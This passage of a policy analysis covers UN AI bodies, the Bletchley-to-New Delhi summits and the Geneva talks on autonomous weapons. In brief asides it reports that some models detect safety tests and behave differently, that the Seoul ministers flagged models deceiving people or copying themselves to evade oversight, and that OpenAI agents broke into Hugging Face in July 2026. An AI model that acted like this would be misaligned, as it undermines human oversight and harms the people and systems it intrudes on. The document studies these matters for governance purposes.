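The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. He put forward the final list, and the Assembly appointed it as a whole. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and eight members come from African countries. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

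The Assembly asked the Panel to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and to publish one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The Panel can add shorter briefs on particular themes. It updates the Assembly up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments approve the summaries of reports line by line. This is slow and sometimes weakens the wording, but governments then find it harder to disown the findings. The AI Panel decides for itself what to publish, so it can work faster and with less political interference. However, a government that dislikes a finding can more easily say it never agreed to it.

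The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, academics and civil society. Its agenda includes capacity gaps, open-source models, safety and the compatibility of national rules. Natorski argues that states still control the agenda, the negotiations and how commitments are carried out in such forums, even though other participants seem to be on the same level.

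Both bodies exclude military uses, which the Assembly handles in separate resolutions. The exclusion probably made agreement possible, since Russia and the United States were unlikely to let a panel of foreign scientists assess their armed forces. Scientists from rival countries might also have found it hard to work together if their governments expected them to discuss weapons.

In practice, the limit has excluded military uses of AI but not all security questions. The Panel's first report describes how an advanced model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It also considers whether AI could help private groups make biological weapons. Because the Panel may study a commercial model that is useful to an attacker, it can fill part of the gap that Boulanin and colleagues saw between civilian and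 military talks. It could not easily examine what an army had done with the same model.

### The vote on the Panel

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with China and Russia. The other 72 member states did not vote, so the result shows how isolated Washington was but not that the whole Assembly was enthusiastic.

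The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should keep to its core missions, such as peace and human rights, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate, so her objection makes more sense as a worry about what other governments might later build on its findings.

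Ukraine supported the Panel but had serious reservations about the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to run a leading state-owned bank. Panel members are supposed to act independently of their governments, but Ukraine's objection shows that governments may not believe they do. As a partial remedy, Britain's representative suggested that the members agree on and publish rules for how they would use evidence and settle disagreements.

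### The Panel's first report

The Panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. Its main warning is that governments face an "evidence dilemma", because by the time they have firm evidence of a risk from AI, it may be too late to act. United Nations experts found that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that officials see mainly the results that developers choose to share. Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. The report also repeats Bengio's warning to the Security Council that nobody can guarantee AI will follow its instructions.

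According to Tanner and colleagues, Ressa and Bengio decided against recommending policies, arguing that doing so would make the Panel's evidence political. The members also claim only broad agreement on the text, so no member has to endorse every point. Even so, a report that scientists from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel could all put their names to can help a diplomat decide which expert to believe.

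The Panel can't do much about the problem it describes, however. Its task is to review existing research, and it has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records. If a developer keeps a dangerous result to itself, the Panel will probably miss it.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's own approach strengthens the dominance of a few companies and countries. The criticism fits at least one idea in the report, giving local developers cheaper access to leading models and computing power. That would help a start-up in Nairobi now, but it would also make the start-up a customer of the companies whose dominance worries the Panel. The report also discusses models that anyone can download and adapt, which would leave users less dependent on those companies. But users can remove these models' safeguards,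 and the producer cannot stop them.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States had stayed away from the launch the year before, but this time it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. Guterres repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons at the opening, although the subject was outside the Dialogue's mandate.

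Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This ranking doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones, but it helps explain why the Assembly's texts focus more on sharing AI than on restraining it.

The meeting's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary. They saw "emerging convergence" on building countries' capacity as well as their access to AI, and on sustained investment to narrow the divide, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They also saw convergence on human rights, especially the protection of children, and on the view that no government or company can govern AI alone. No state had to sign the summary, so a government that disagreed could leave it unanswered.

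Some of the specialists Tanner and colleagues heard from thought the Dialogue had given governments in the global South their first real chance to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, asked in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for existing commitments to be put into practice, with financing and measurable progress.

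### Rival offers outside the Assembly

Outside the UN, China and the United States are courting the same countries. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan supports the UN's new bodies and promises poorer countries help with infrastructure and training. At the 2026 conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organisation, with its provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the July discussion noted that its members included no Western and few African countries, and thought it offered more show than firm commitments.

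Although the forum has close ties to Western policymaking, those participants acknowledged that China had already helped other countries by releasing models that anyone can download, and that some firms were choosing these where American products were expensive or unavailable. China's diplomacy and commercial interests align on this issue. At the UN, it asked the new Panel to make capacity-building a core issue, and countries that gain capacity may well build it on Chinese models.

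The American offer is Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. At the summit, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement that favours growth over regulation. Initial funding is modest, with three planned agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. Several specialists asked what members would receive.

The European Union supports the UN process and has also joined Pax Silica. In Geneva, its representative asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU already has a binding law on AI, so it has an economic reason to want other countries to adopt rules too. It has just postponed that law's duties for high-risk products by 16 months, which suggests it faces some of the same competitive pressure it warns others about.

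### What the agreements cost

The leading states gave up little to reach agreement in the Assembly. None of the four texts obliges them to sell chips, open a laboratory to inspectors or pay into a fund. Developing countries had asked for technology and money, but they received encouragement, a share of the seats on the Panel and a place in the Dialogue. Negotiators left out military AI, where commitments might have required concessions from the great powers.

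The United States let the resolution through in August 2025 but voted against appointing the Panel six months later, although the Panel had gained no new powers in between. The light burden on states therefore does not explain the American reversal. Nor had the United States stayed silent in August to avoid standing alone, since at the same meeting it asked for a vote on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against. A government that rejects global governance on principle may come to object even to an advisory body.

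Agreements that commit states to so little also do little to build trust, because no state gains much by breaking a promise to attend a discussion. The Panel may still reduce misperception by giving governments a common account of what AI can do, but it cannot tell them how another government will use AI.

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI to help countries build capacity. Contributing to it would test states' commitment more seriously than voting does, because any contribution would be a more costly signal. The fund would have to narrow a very large gap. The Panel's report projects that five American technology companies will together invest about $770 billion in 2026, roughly five times as much as in 2023.

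The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Members could extend the mandate by majority vote even if the United States objected, but they could not make the United States take part.

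## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Outside the UN, governments have discussed mainly civilian AI at a series of summits, each with a different host. The host invites the participants and leads the drafting of a declaration, which any government can decline to endorse. The declarations are political and create no legal duties. Twenty-eight countries endorsed the first in 2023, and 90 endorsed the fourth in 2026. Over the same period, warnings about catastrophe disappeared from the declarations.

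### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It focused mainly on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because people fail to control them. The 28 countries included China and the United States, which had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China two weeks earlier.

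The promises were much milder than the warning, and a government could keep them without changing any laws. Governments agreed to build a common scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own safety policies, accepting that these might differ from country to country.

The second summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced a more precise statement from ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) describes two abilities that could make a model a severe risk: helping non-state groups develop or acquire chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, which governments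 could have used to test models if they had agreed on them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

Sixteen companies, among them Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, also made voluntary safety pledges and were due to report on their progress at the next summit. The ministers' statement described the danger more usefully than the Bletchley text had, but the Chinese government, one of the two that matter most, did not endorse it. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says the reasons are unclear but notes speculation that the summit could be seen as promoting a Western view of AI governance. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had endorsed the Bletchley text, did not endorse the Seoul one either, while Mexico and New Zealand were new endorsers.

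### The change of subject in Paris

France organised the third summit, the AI Action Summit, with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. Bruun and colleagues explain that the organisers wanted to move beyond a narrow focus on safety and frontier AI, towards practical uses that would spread AI's benefits and support the Sustainable Development Goals. Governments had already mentioned the digital divide at Bletchley Park and put innovation and inclusivity beside safety in Seoul, so the change was less abrupt than the new name suggests. In Paris, though, safety was only part of one of six priorities. The other five were access to AI, innovation, jobs, the environment and international cooperation.

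Sixty-two states, including China, signed the Paris declaration, as did the African Union and the EU. Britain and the United States refused. France had not invited Russia to the summit.

The British government gave national security and global governance as its reasons. Three days after the summit it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests its concern about security was genuine. Britain may also have been following Washington's lead, as some commentators thought.

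The American reasons are harder to establish. Natorski, relying on a press report, attributes both refusals to the declaration's references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Bruun and colleagues report a broader interpretation, that the American refusal followed from the new administration's opposition to regulation. Vice-President J. D. Vance warned in his speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. His warning fits the broader interpretation but does not explain why the administration objected to a declaration that imposed no regulation.

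Many researchers, campaigners and people in the industry who had hoped for commitments on advanced AI thought France had abandoned safety. Bengio had led a major scientific report on the subject, but the organisers did not invite him to present it in the official programme, and he discussed it at side events instead. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI's extreme risks, urged governments not to sign.

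Others welcomed the change because they thought the earlier summits had neglected harms people were already suffering. They wanted governments to discuss biased models, products that work poorly outside the English-speaking world and the energy large models use. They also welcomed the EU's promise of public money for AI research, which would make the field less dependent on companies.

These subjects deserved a place at the summit, but France could have included them without dropping unfinished business. Companies could have reported on their Seoul pledges in a session of an hour or two. What happened to the main promises from the first two summits supports the critics on this narrower point.

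| Promise | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific report on advanced AI | Britain, with other governments' support | Interim edition in May 2024, full edition in January 2025 |
| Cooperation on the science of AI safety | Ten countries and the EU, in Seoul | A network of AI safety institutes first met in November 2024 |
| Proposals on thresholds for severe risks | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU, in Seoul | Thresholds were not among the six priorities in Paris |
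| Reports on voluntary safety pledges | 16 companies, in Seoul | The Paris programme gave them no clear opportunity |

The first two promises had institutions with staff to carry them out, but the other two depended on the next host, which had its own priorities and had not made the promises. Companies could still work on their pledges at home, and several published safety policies. But without a common occasion for companies to report, other governments found it harder to compare what they had promised with what they had done.

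This was a missed chance to build trust. A state learns something about its partners when they keep a small promise, and it risks little if they break it. But it learns this only if somebody checks whether they kept it, and the summit series has no permanent secretariat to do so.

### Ninety signatures in New Delhi

India held the fourth summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. Jett and Perlo (2026), in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, say its pitch was that Washington and Beijing should not decide AI's future alone. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), many participants hoped the summit would help middle powers shape AI, and some left with mixed feelings.

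The declaration appeared on 21 February, a day later than expected. Press reports give different totals because governments kept joining. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on the first day. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include the United States, China, Britain, Russia, Iran and Israel.

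India won these signatures with a text that commits its signatories to almost nothing. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "risk", "safety" and "governance" never appear. The text also omits "inclusive" and "sustainable", the words that reportedly offended the US government a year earlier. Governments "take note" of a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful AI projects and a network of scientific institutions. In diplomatic usage, that phrase implies neither approval nor disapproval. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", which an American government opposed to regulation could easily accept.

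Nine days earlier, the United States had voted against the membership of the UN's scientific panel, although the panel, like the New Delhi declaration, cannot bind anyone. A likely explanation is that the panel will keep publishing findings that Washington doesn't control, while the declaration creates no such body. The United States' support for the declaration is therefore weak evidence that its views have changed.

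*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), a newsletter article, describes the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. That description looked outdated five months later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the evasion of human oversight that ministers had discussed in Seoul was no longer only theoretical. Governments that had endorsed all four summit declarations still had no common procedure for responding to such evasion.

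### Shared facts before shared rules

The most durable product of the summits is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads. After the Bletchley summit, a British minister told Parliament that the report would distil the latest research worldwide into a common understanding of what frontier AI can do and how dangerous it is. In Seoul, governments resolved to support further editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

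The idea is that governments often argue about a rule when they disagree about a fact. If one government thinks that a model can help amateurs make a biological weapon and another does not, they are unlikely to agree on a test for it. Experts can try to settle the factual question without committing anyone to a policy. In the interim edition, the experts sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malfunctions, malicious use and wider effects on society, and left governments to decide how much risk to accept.

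This approach has worked before. In 1979, governments on both sides of the Cold War signed a convention on air pollution. It set no limits on emissions but supported a monitoring network that traced how sulphur drifted between countries. Six years later, many of the parties agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. Britain and the United States stayed out, which shows that a government can accept the measurements and still refuse to cut emissions. AI is also harder to measure, because a government can put up a monitoring station at its border, but much of the evidence about advanced models is inside the companies that build them.

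More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The contributors openly acknowledged their disagreements. Some experts consider loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others find them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. Economists also disagree about whether new jobs will replace those that AI eliminates.

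Such disagreements limit the report's usefulness to negotiators, because governments can quote the sceptics to oppose rules or the worried experts to support them. The report still helps because two governments that accept its account of what models can do today no longer have to argue about current capabilities, even if they disagree about the models of 2030.

The new UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, does much the same work with a wider remit. A sceptical government would have more reason to believe a finding that both groups reached independently, but the groups are less independent than they look because they share a leader.

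### Many forums, few regular participants

Two scientific bodies with overlapping tasks are a small example of fragmentation. Natorski's study of AI multilateralism, which covers events up to mid-2025, describes the larger problem in the most detail among the works discussed so far. He relied mainly on public documents, but he also observed UN meetings and the REAIM summits on military AI, and he cites a few anonymous interviews. He sorted the forums by whether they existed before they took up AI and by whether outsiders can join.

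Many countries belong to several international groups on AI. Forty-seven governments follow the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Fifty-four states and the EU belong to a group that supports a process begun by the G7, which consists of six large Western economies and Japan. At the UN, the United States and Morocco lead a group of about 70 countries interested in AI, and China and Zambia lead another of about 80.

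Natorski's statement that only a few states take part continuously in the most important forums comes from a UN advisory body. In 2024 that body compared seven initiatives outside the UN and found that only seven countries, all members of the G7, took part in all of them. The figure of 118 countries that took part in none comes from the same comparison.

His evidence shows who leads more clearly than who is active, because documents record which government proposed or signed a text but seldom who spoke in the negotiations or changed a paragraph. The documents do support his main conclusion that states remain in charge.

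The summits have not closed the participation gap either. African countries make up more than a quarter of the UN's members, but they were only three of the 28 national signatories at Bletchley Park (11 per cent) and 12 of the 90 in New Delhi (13 per cent). A small foreign ministry can't send specialists to every meeting, so each new forum favours governments with large staffs. Complaints about fragmentation can also be self-serving. SIPRI records that Russia cited fragmentation when opposing a UN resolution on military AI in 2024. Merging every forum into one that works by consensus would give Russia a veto over the result.

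### Small groups or everyone

One general reason to start small, from Oye's 1985 work on cooperation, is that larger groups find it harder to detect and punish cheating. Small groups can also act faster. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU agreed to coordinate their work, and six months later their safety institutes were meeting as a network.

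The EU shows that a small group of states can influence companies elsewhere if it has a large market. Its AI Act is binding law and applies to products sold in Europe wherever their makers are based. A voluntary code helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. Under the code, makers of the most advanced models assess whether their products could assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, escape human control or manipulate people harmfully. The code covers both of the severe risks that ministers identified in Seoul, and is now backed by law. According to Bruun and colleagues, most major AI companies had signed it by January 2026. Meta refused, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and no Chinese company signed.

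But small groups do not always work well. Fourteen states and the EU founded the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and it grew to 29 members. Natorski reports that it suffered from an unclear mandate, uncertain funding and dominance by France and Canada. In 2024 its members decided to integrate it more closely with the OECD's work.

The best argument for universal forums is that AI affects countries that no small group would invite, and a government left out of writing a rule has less reason to enforce it. Universal forums also let poorer countries bargain together, as the Group of 77 did over the UN panel. But Natorski concludes that the UN has become an additional layer alongside the smaller forums, partly because powerful states use it selectively.

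The larger number of signatories may explain only part of why the New Delhi text was weaker than the Bletchley one. The Bletchley group had 28 members, including the United States and China, and still agreed on a frank warning. Between the two summits, the American government changed and so did the hosts' priorities.

The right number of participating countries depends on the task. A few governments with capable laboratories can develop better tests for AI models, and everyone else can use them. Talks on sharing access to AI need to include poorer countries, because they know what they lack. Limits on the most dangerous models need the agreement of both the United States and China, and if either refuses, more signatories will not make up for it.

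## The talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for longer than any other use of AI. They first met on the subject in Geneva in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026, after a week of talks, the treaty's parties agreed to spend two more years on an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. Most of them wanted binding rules, but the CCW decides by consensus, so each of its 128 parties has a veto.

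An autonomous weapon finds its own targets, so the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or where and when (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone whose pilot chooses each target by video link is not autonomous. Some autonomous weapons use no AI in the modern sense. For example, warships have carried guns since the 1980s that can fire by themselves at incoming missiles.

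### From principles to a draft

The parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) regulate weapons through separate protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The laser protocol of 1995 is the most encouraging precedent, because governments banned the weapon before any army had used it widely, and China, Russia and the United States all joined. But they gave up little, because their armies have other ways to disable soldiers. Autonomy is worth much more to them, because a drone that needs no radio link can keep attacking when the enemy jams radio signals.

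The talks on autonomous weapons were informal until 2017, when a group of government experts took them over. By 2019 the group had agreed on principles that did not require any government to give up a weapon: international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and people remain responsible for using them because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

At the treaty's review conference in December 2021, a majority of states wanted to start negotiating new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing it. The United States instead proposed two years of work on a code of conduct, but few others supported it. The conference agreed only to ten more days of discussion in 2022.

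In November 2023 the parties gave the expert group the clearer task of formulating, by the end of 2026, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Elements are parts such as definitions and prohibitions. This wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, so Austria, which wants one, and Russia, which does not, could work on the same paragraphs. A state could also accept a paragraph without revealing whether it would ever accept it as law.

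The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, a draft that he revised as the talks went on. Its five parts covered the definition of the weapons, humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to ensure compliance, and responsibility. In September 2025, delegations discussed his revised definition and, the next day, a Red Cross suggestion about the weapons' main functions, according to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

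Unlike speeches about the future of war, this method made delegations explain which words they could not accept. But the *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had reached by that December, opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any state could therefore reopen any paragraph on the last day.

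### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use without violating humanitarian law. The second would allow all others, within limits.

A drone that attacks anyone it detects because it can't tell a soldier from a farmer would belong in the first tier. A drone that reliably recognises tanks would belong in the second. It might be lawful in an empty desert but not in a town, where it could not estimate how many people an explosion would kill, so rules might limit the area it searches, how long it flies and what it may attack.

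On its own, the first tier would mostly restate existing law, because humanitarian law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target. It could still be useful. Each government now decides for itself whether its weapons comply, and agreed criteria would make a bad decision easier to challenge.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants broader bans, on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and on all autonomous weapons that target people. The second ban would cover even a drone that recognised soldiers perfectly, so armies would have to give up weapons that current law may allow.

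### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Much of the argument has been about single words, such as "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it in the definition, pointing out that it is in the group's title and mandate. Most other states wanted to delete it, arguing that whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and that the word could create a loophole for weapons that wound people or destroy equipment. The ICRC suggested keeping the word but adding that the definition did not exclude weapons without lethal effects. Bruun and colleagues report that this proposal won wide support, at first even from Israel and the United States.

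Governments also disagreed about whether the definition should include the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted it to cover only weapons that identify possible targets, select one and attack it. They feared that a definition without "identify" might include ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could make the definition too narrow.

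Four examples show what is at stake, although a lawyer could argue about each of them.

| Weapon | "Lethal", read strictly, with "identify, select and engage" | "Identify, select and engage", without "lethal" | "Select and engage" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches for soldiers and attacks them | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Drone that destroys unstaffed radar stations it finds | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
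| Drone that chooses among trucks an analyst has already identified | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered, but some states worry |

The trucks are the most awkward case, because an army could avoid the rules by identifying targets before the drone takes off. The December 2025 draft kept the word "identify" but partly closed this gap by defining the weapon as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". Targeting software on a separate computer could count as a component, but a human analyst could not.

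A narrow definition can also let a state support a ban without giving up much. In 2018 China described the weapons it considered unacceptable as lethal, free of human intervention from start to finish, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what people expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China could support banning its use and still develop nearly everything its army was likely to need.

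Whether anyone already uses autonomous weapons also depends on the definition. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* calls them a reality and defines them as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Experts cited by the news agency DPA, however, see no evidence yet that any army is using *fully* autonomous lethal weapons. Both could be right. It is also hard to tell from public information how much a person was involved in a particular strike.

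### Does the law already require human control?

Some states have long argued that humanitarian law requires "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Others replied that the human involvement the law requires depends on the circumstances. The chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, tried to bring the two sides together with the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and most states endorsed it in 2025. India and Israel had reservations, partly because it was unclear whether the phrase applied to the design of a weapon as well as its use.

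Delegations agreed on the phrase but left its legal status open. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that existing law already implies human control and judgment. The United States regarded them as useful guidance for complying with the law, but not as legal requirements in themselves.

Suppose a commander sends 50 drones to attack military vehicles in a valley over the next 12 hours, and nobody monitors them. On the Austrian view, he may have broken the law by failing to control them, even if no civilian dies. He could answer, on the American view, that tests had shown the drones to be accurate and that he took the required precautions. The dispute matters most for governments that never join a treaty, because they would have to exercise human control only if existing law already requires it.

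The text the group finally agreed on in September 2026 treats control as necessary for complying with humanitarian law, but the dispute continued. According to a United Nations transcript of the closing session, Türkiye said that the wording created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Türkiye and the United States both referred to "control and human judgment". If that is the agreed wording, "human" now describes only the judgment, and a government could argue that software may provide part of the control.

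### What survived in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Presenting it to the treaty's parties the following week, In den Bosch called the result "monumental", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report's elements included a definition, prohibitions and regulations, and measures on responsibility. The American delegate said that the group had long been unable to agree on a definition.

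Governments gave up several safeguards to reach this agreement. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post account based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. According to that account, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. They removed requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. They also removed a provision on ethics.

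Human Rights Watch found that references to the design and development of the weapons had also been removed, as had references to explainability and traceability, which help investigators work out why a machine chose a target. The American and Russian governments did not answer the newspaper's questions. Austria's delegate supported the general account without naming anyone, saying that "a few delegations" had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

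Dropping the rule that a person must review targets may matter most. A strict version would have come close to banning autonomous weapons, because a weapon that waits for this review does not attack without further human action. The rule could also have covered software that only recommends targets to people, which belongs to the wider subject of military AI. SIPRI (2025) had warned that states might be missing an opportunity to align the discussions on autonomous weapons and military AI.

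Some gaps were due more to lack of time than to lack of will. The French and American delegates both wanted further work on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. This is difficult to decide for software, because an update can change how a weapon chooses targets without changing its hardware. France also wanted to discuss limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

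### Why one objection is enough

Consensus among many states is hard to reach even when each one is almost certain to agree. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 28 per cent (0.99^128 ≈ 0.28). For the text to have an even chance, each party's probability of objecting would have to fall to about 0.54 per cent.

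In practice, states' objections are correlated. Most parties would rarely block a text alone, but a few do so regularly and watch one another. Suppose only three states might object, each with a probability of one half. At least one objects 87.5 per cent of the time if they decide independently, but 50 per cent of the time if they always act together.

If one government, such as Russia, has already rejected a paragraph, others with the same doubts can stay silent and avoid the blame. The number of open objectors may therefore understate the opposition.

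The calculation also leaves out bargaining. Negotiators rewrite the text until the most reluctant state can accept it, as they did in September. Consensus therefore leads to a weaker agreement more often than to no agreement, and supporters of stronger rules have to decide whether the weaker one is still worth having.

### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly can act without the objectors' consent. In December 2025 it adopted its third resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. China, Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained.

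The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution and Israel had abstained, but both voted against the new one, which urged the CCW's parties to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". Bruun and colleagues think the change of American administration, greater tension between states and objections to the wording probably help to explain why both voted no.

In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament before the Assembly votes, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to the Straits Times article *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The opponents were the same as in 2025 except for Burundi. China abstained again, maintaining what the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde called a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

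The ICRC cites the 163 states as calling for negotiations on an instrument, but they have not all committed to the same thing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, up from 42 that had joined a statement to that effect in September 2025. At the November conference, about 100 countries backed legally binding rules within a short time. A vote in New York is the least demanding of these commitments, because it does not oblige a state to sign any resulting treaty.

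Discussions in New York can also cover more than the Geneva talks, which concentrate on the law of armed conflict and largely leave police use aside. In May 2025, 96 states took part in two days of informal consultations in New York, where they could discuss the use of autonomous weapons by police forces and armed groups. Most of these states still preferred the CCW as the main forum, at least for now.

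### Two more years

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, and demanded that they speak only at the end. No other state supported its demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the conference decides by consensus, so Russia could block the agenda alone.

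The same day, the Russian representative promised the conference his country's "full, positive and constructive support". Kydd considered such easily given assurances worthless as signals. Delegations continued their talks informally. On the Thursday, Russia asked for changes to parts of the draft report that had nothing to do with autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

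Governments disagreed sharply about what the talks should produce, as well as about procedure. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations and wanted a binding treaty within a year. The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument. France sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding rules.

On 21 November, the parties agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. That word suggests that governments intend to conclude an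 agreement, while experts can elaborate a text that no government has committed to adopt.

The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the group must now produce an instrument, not just elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. She admitted that Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. Anews reports that she was also disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the parties from reviewing how well they were carrying out the existing convention while civilian casualties were rising.

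The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

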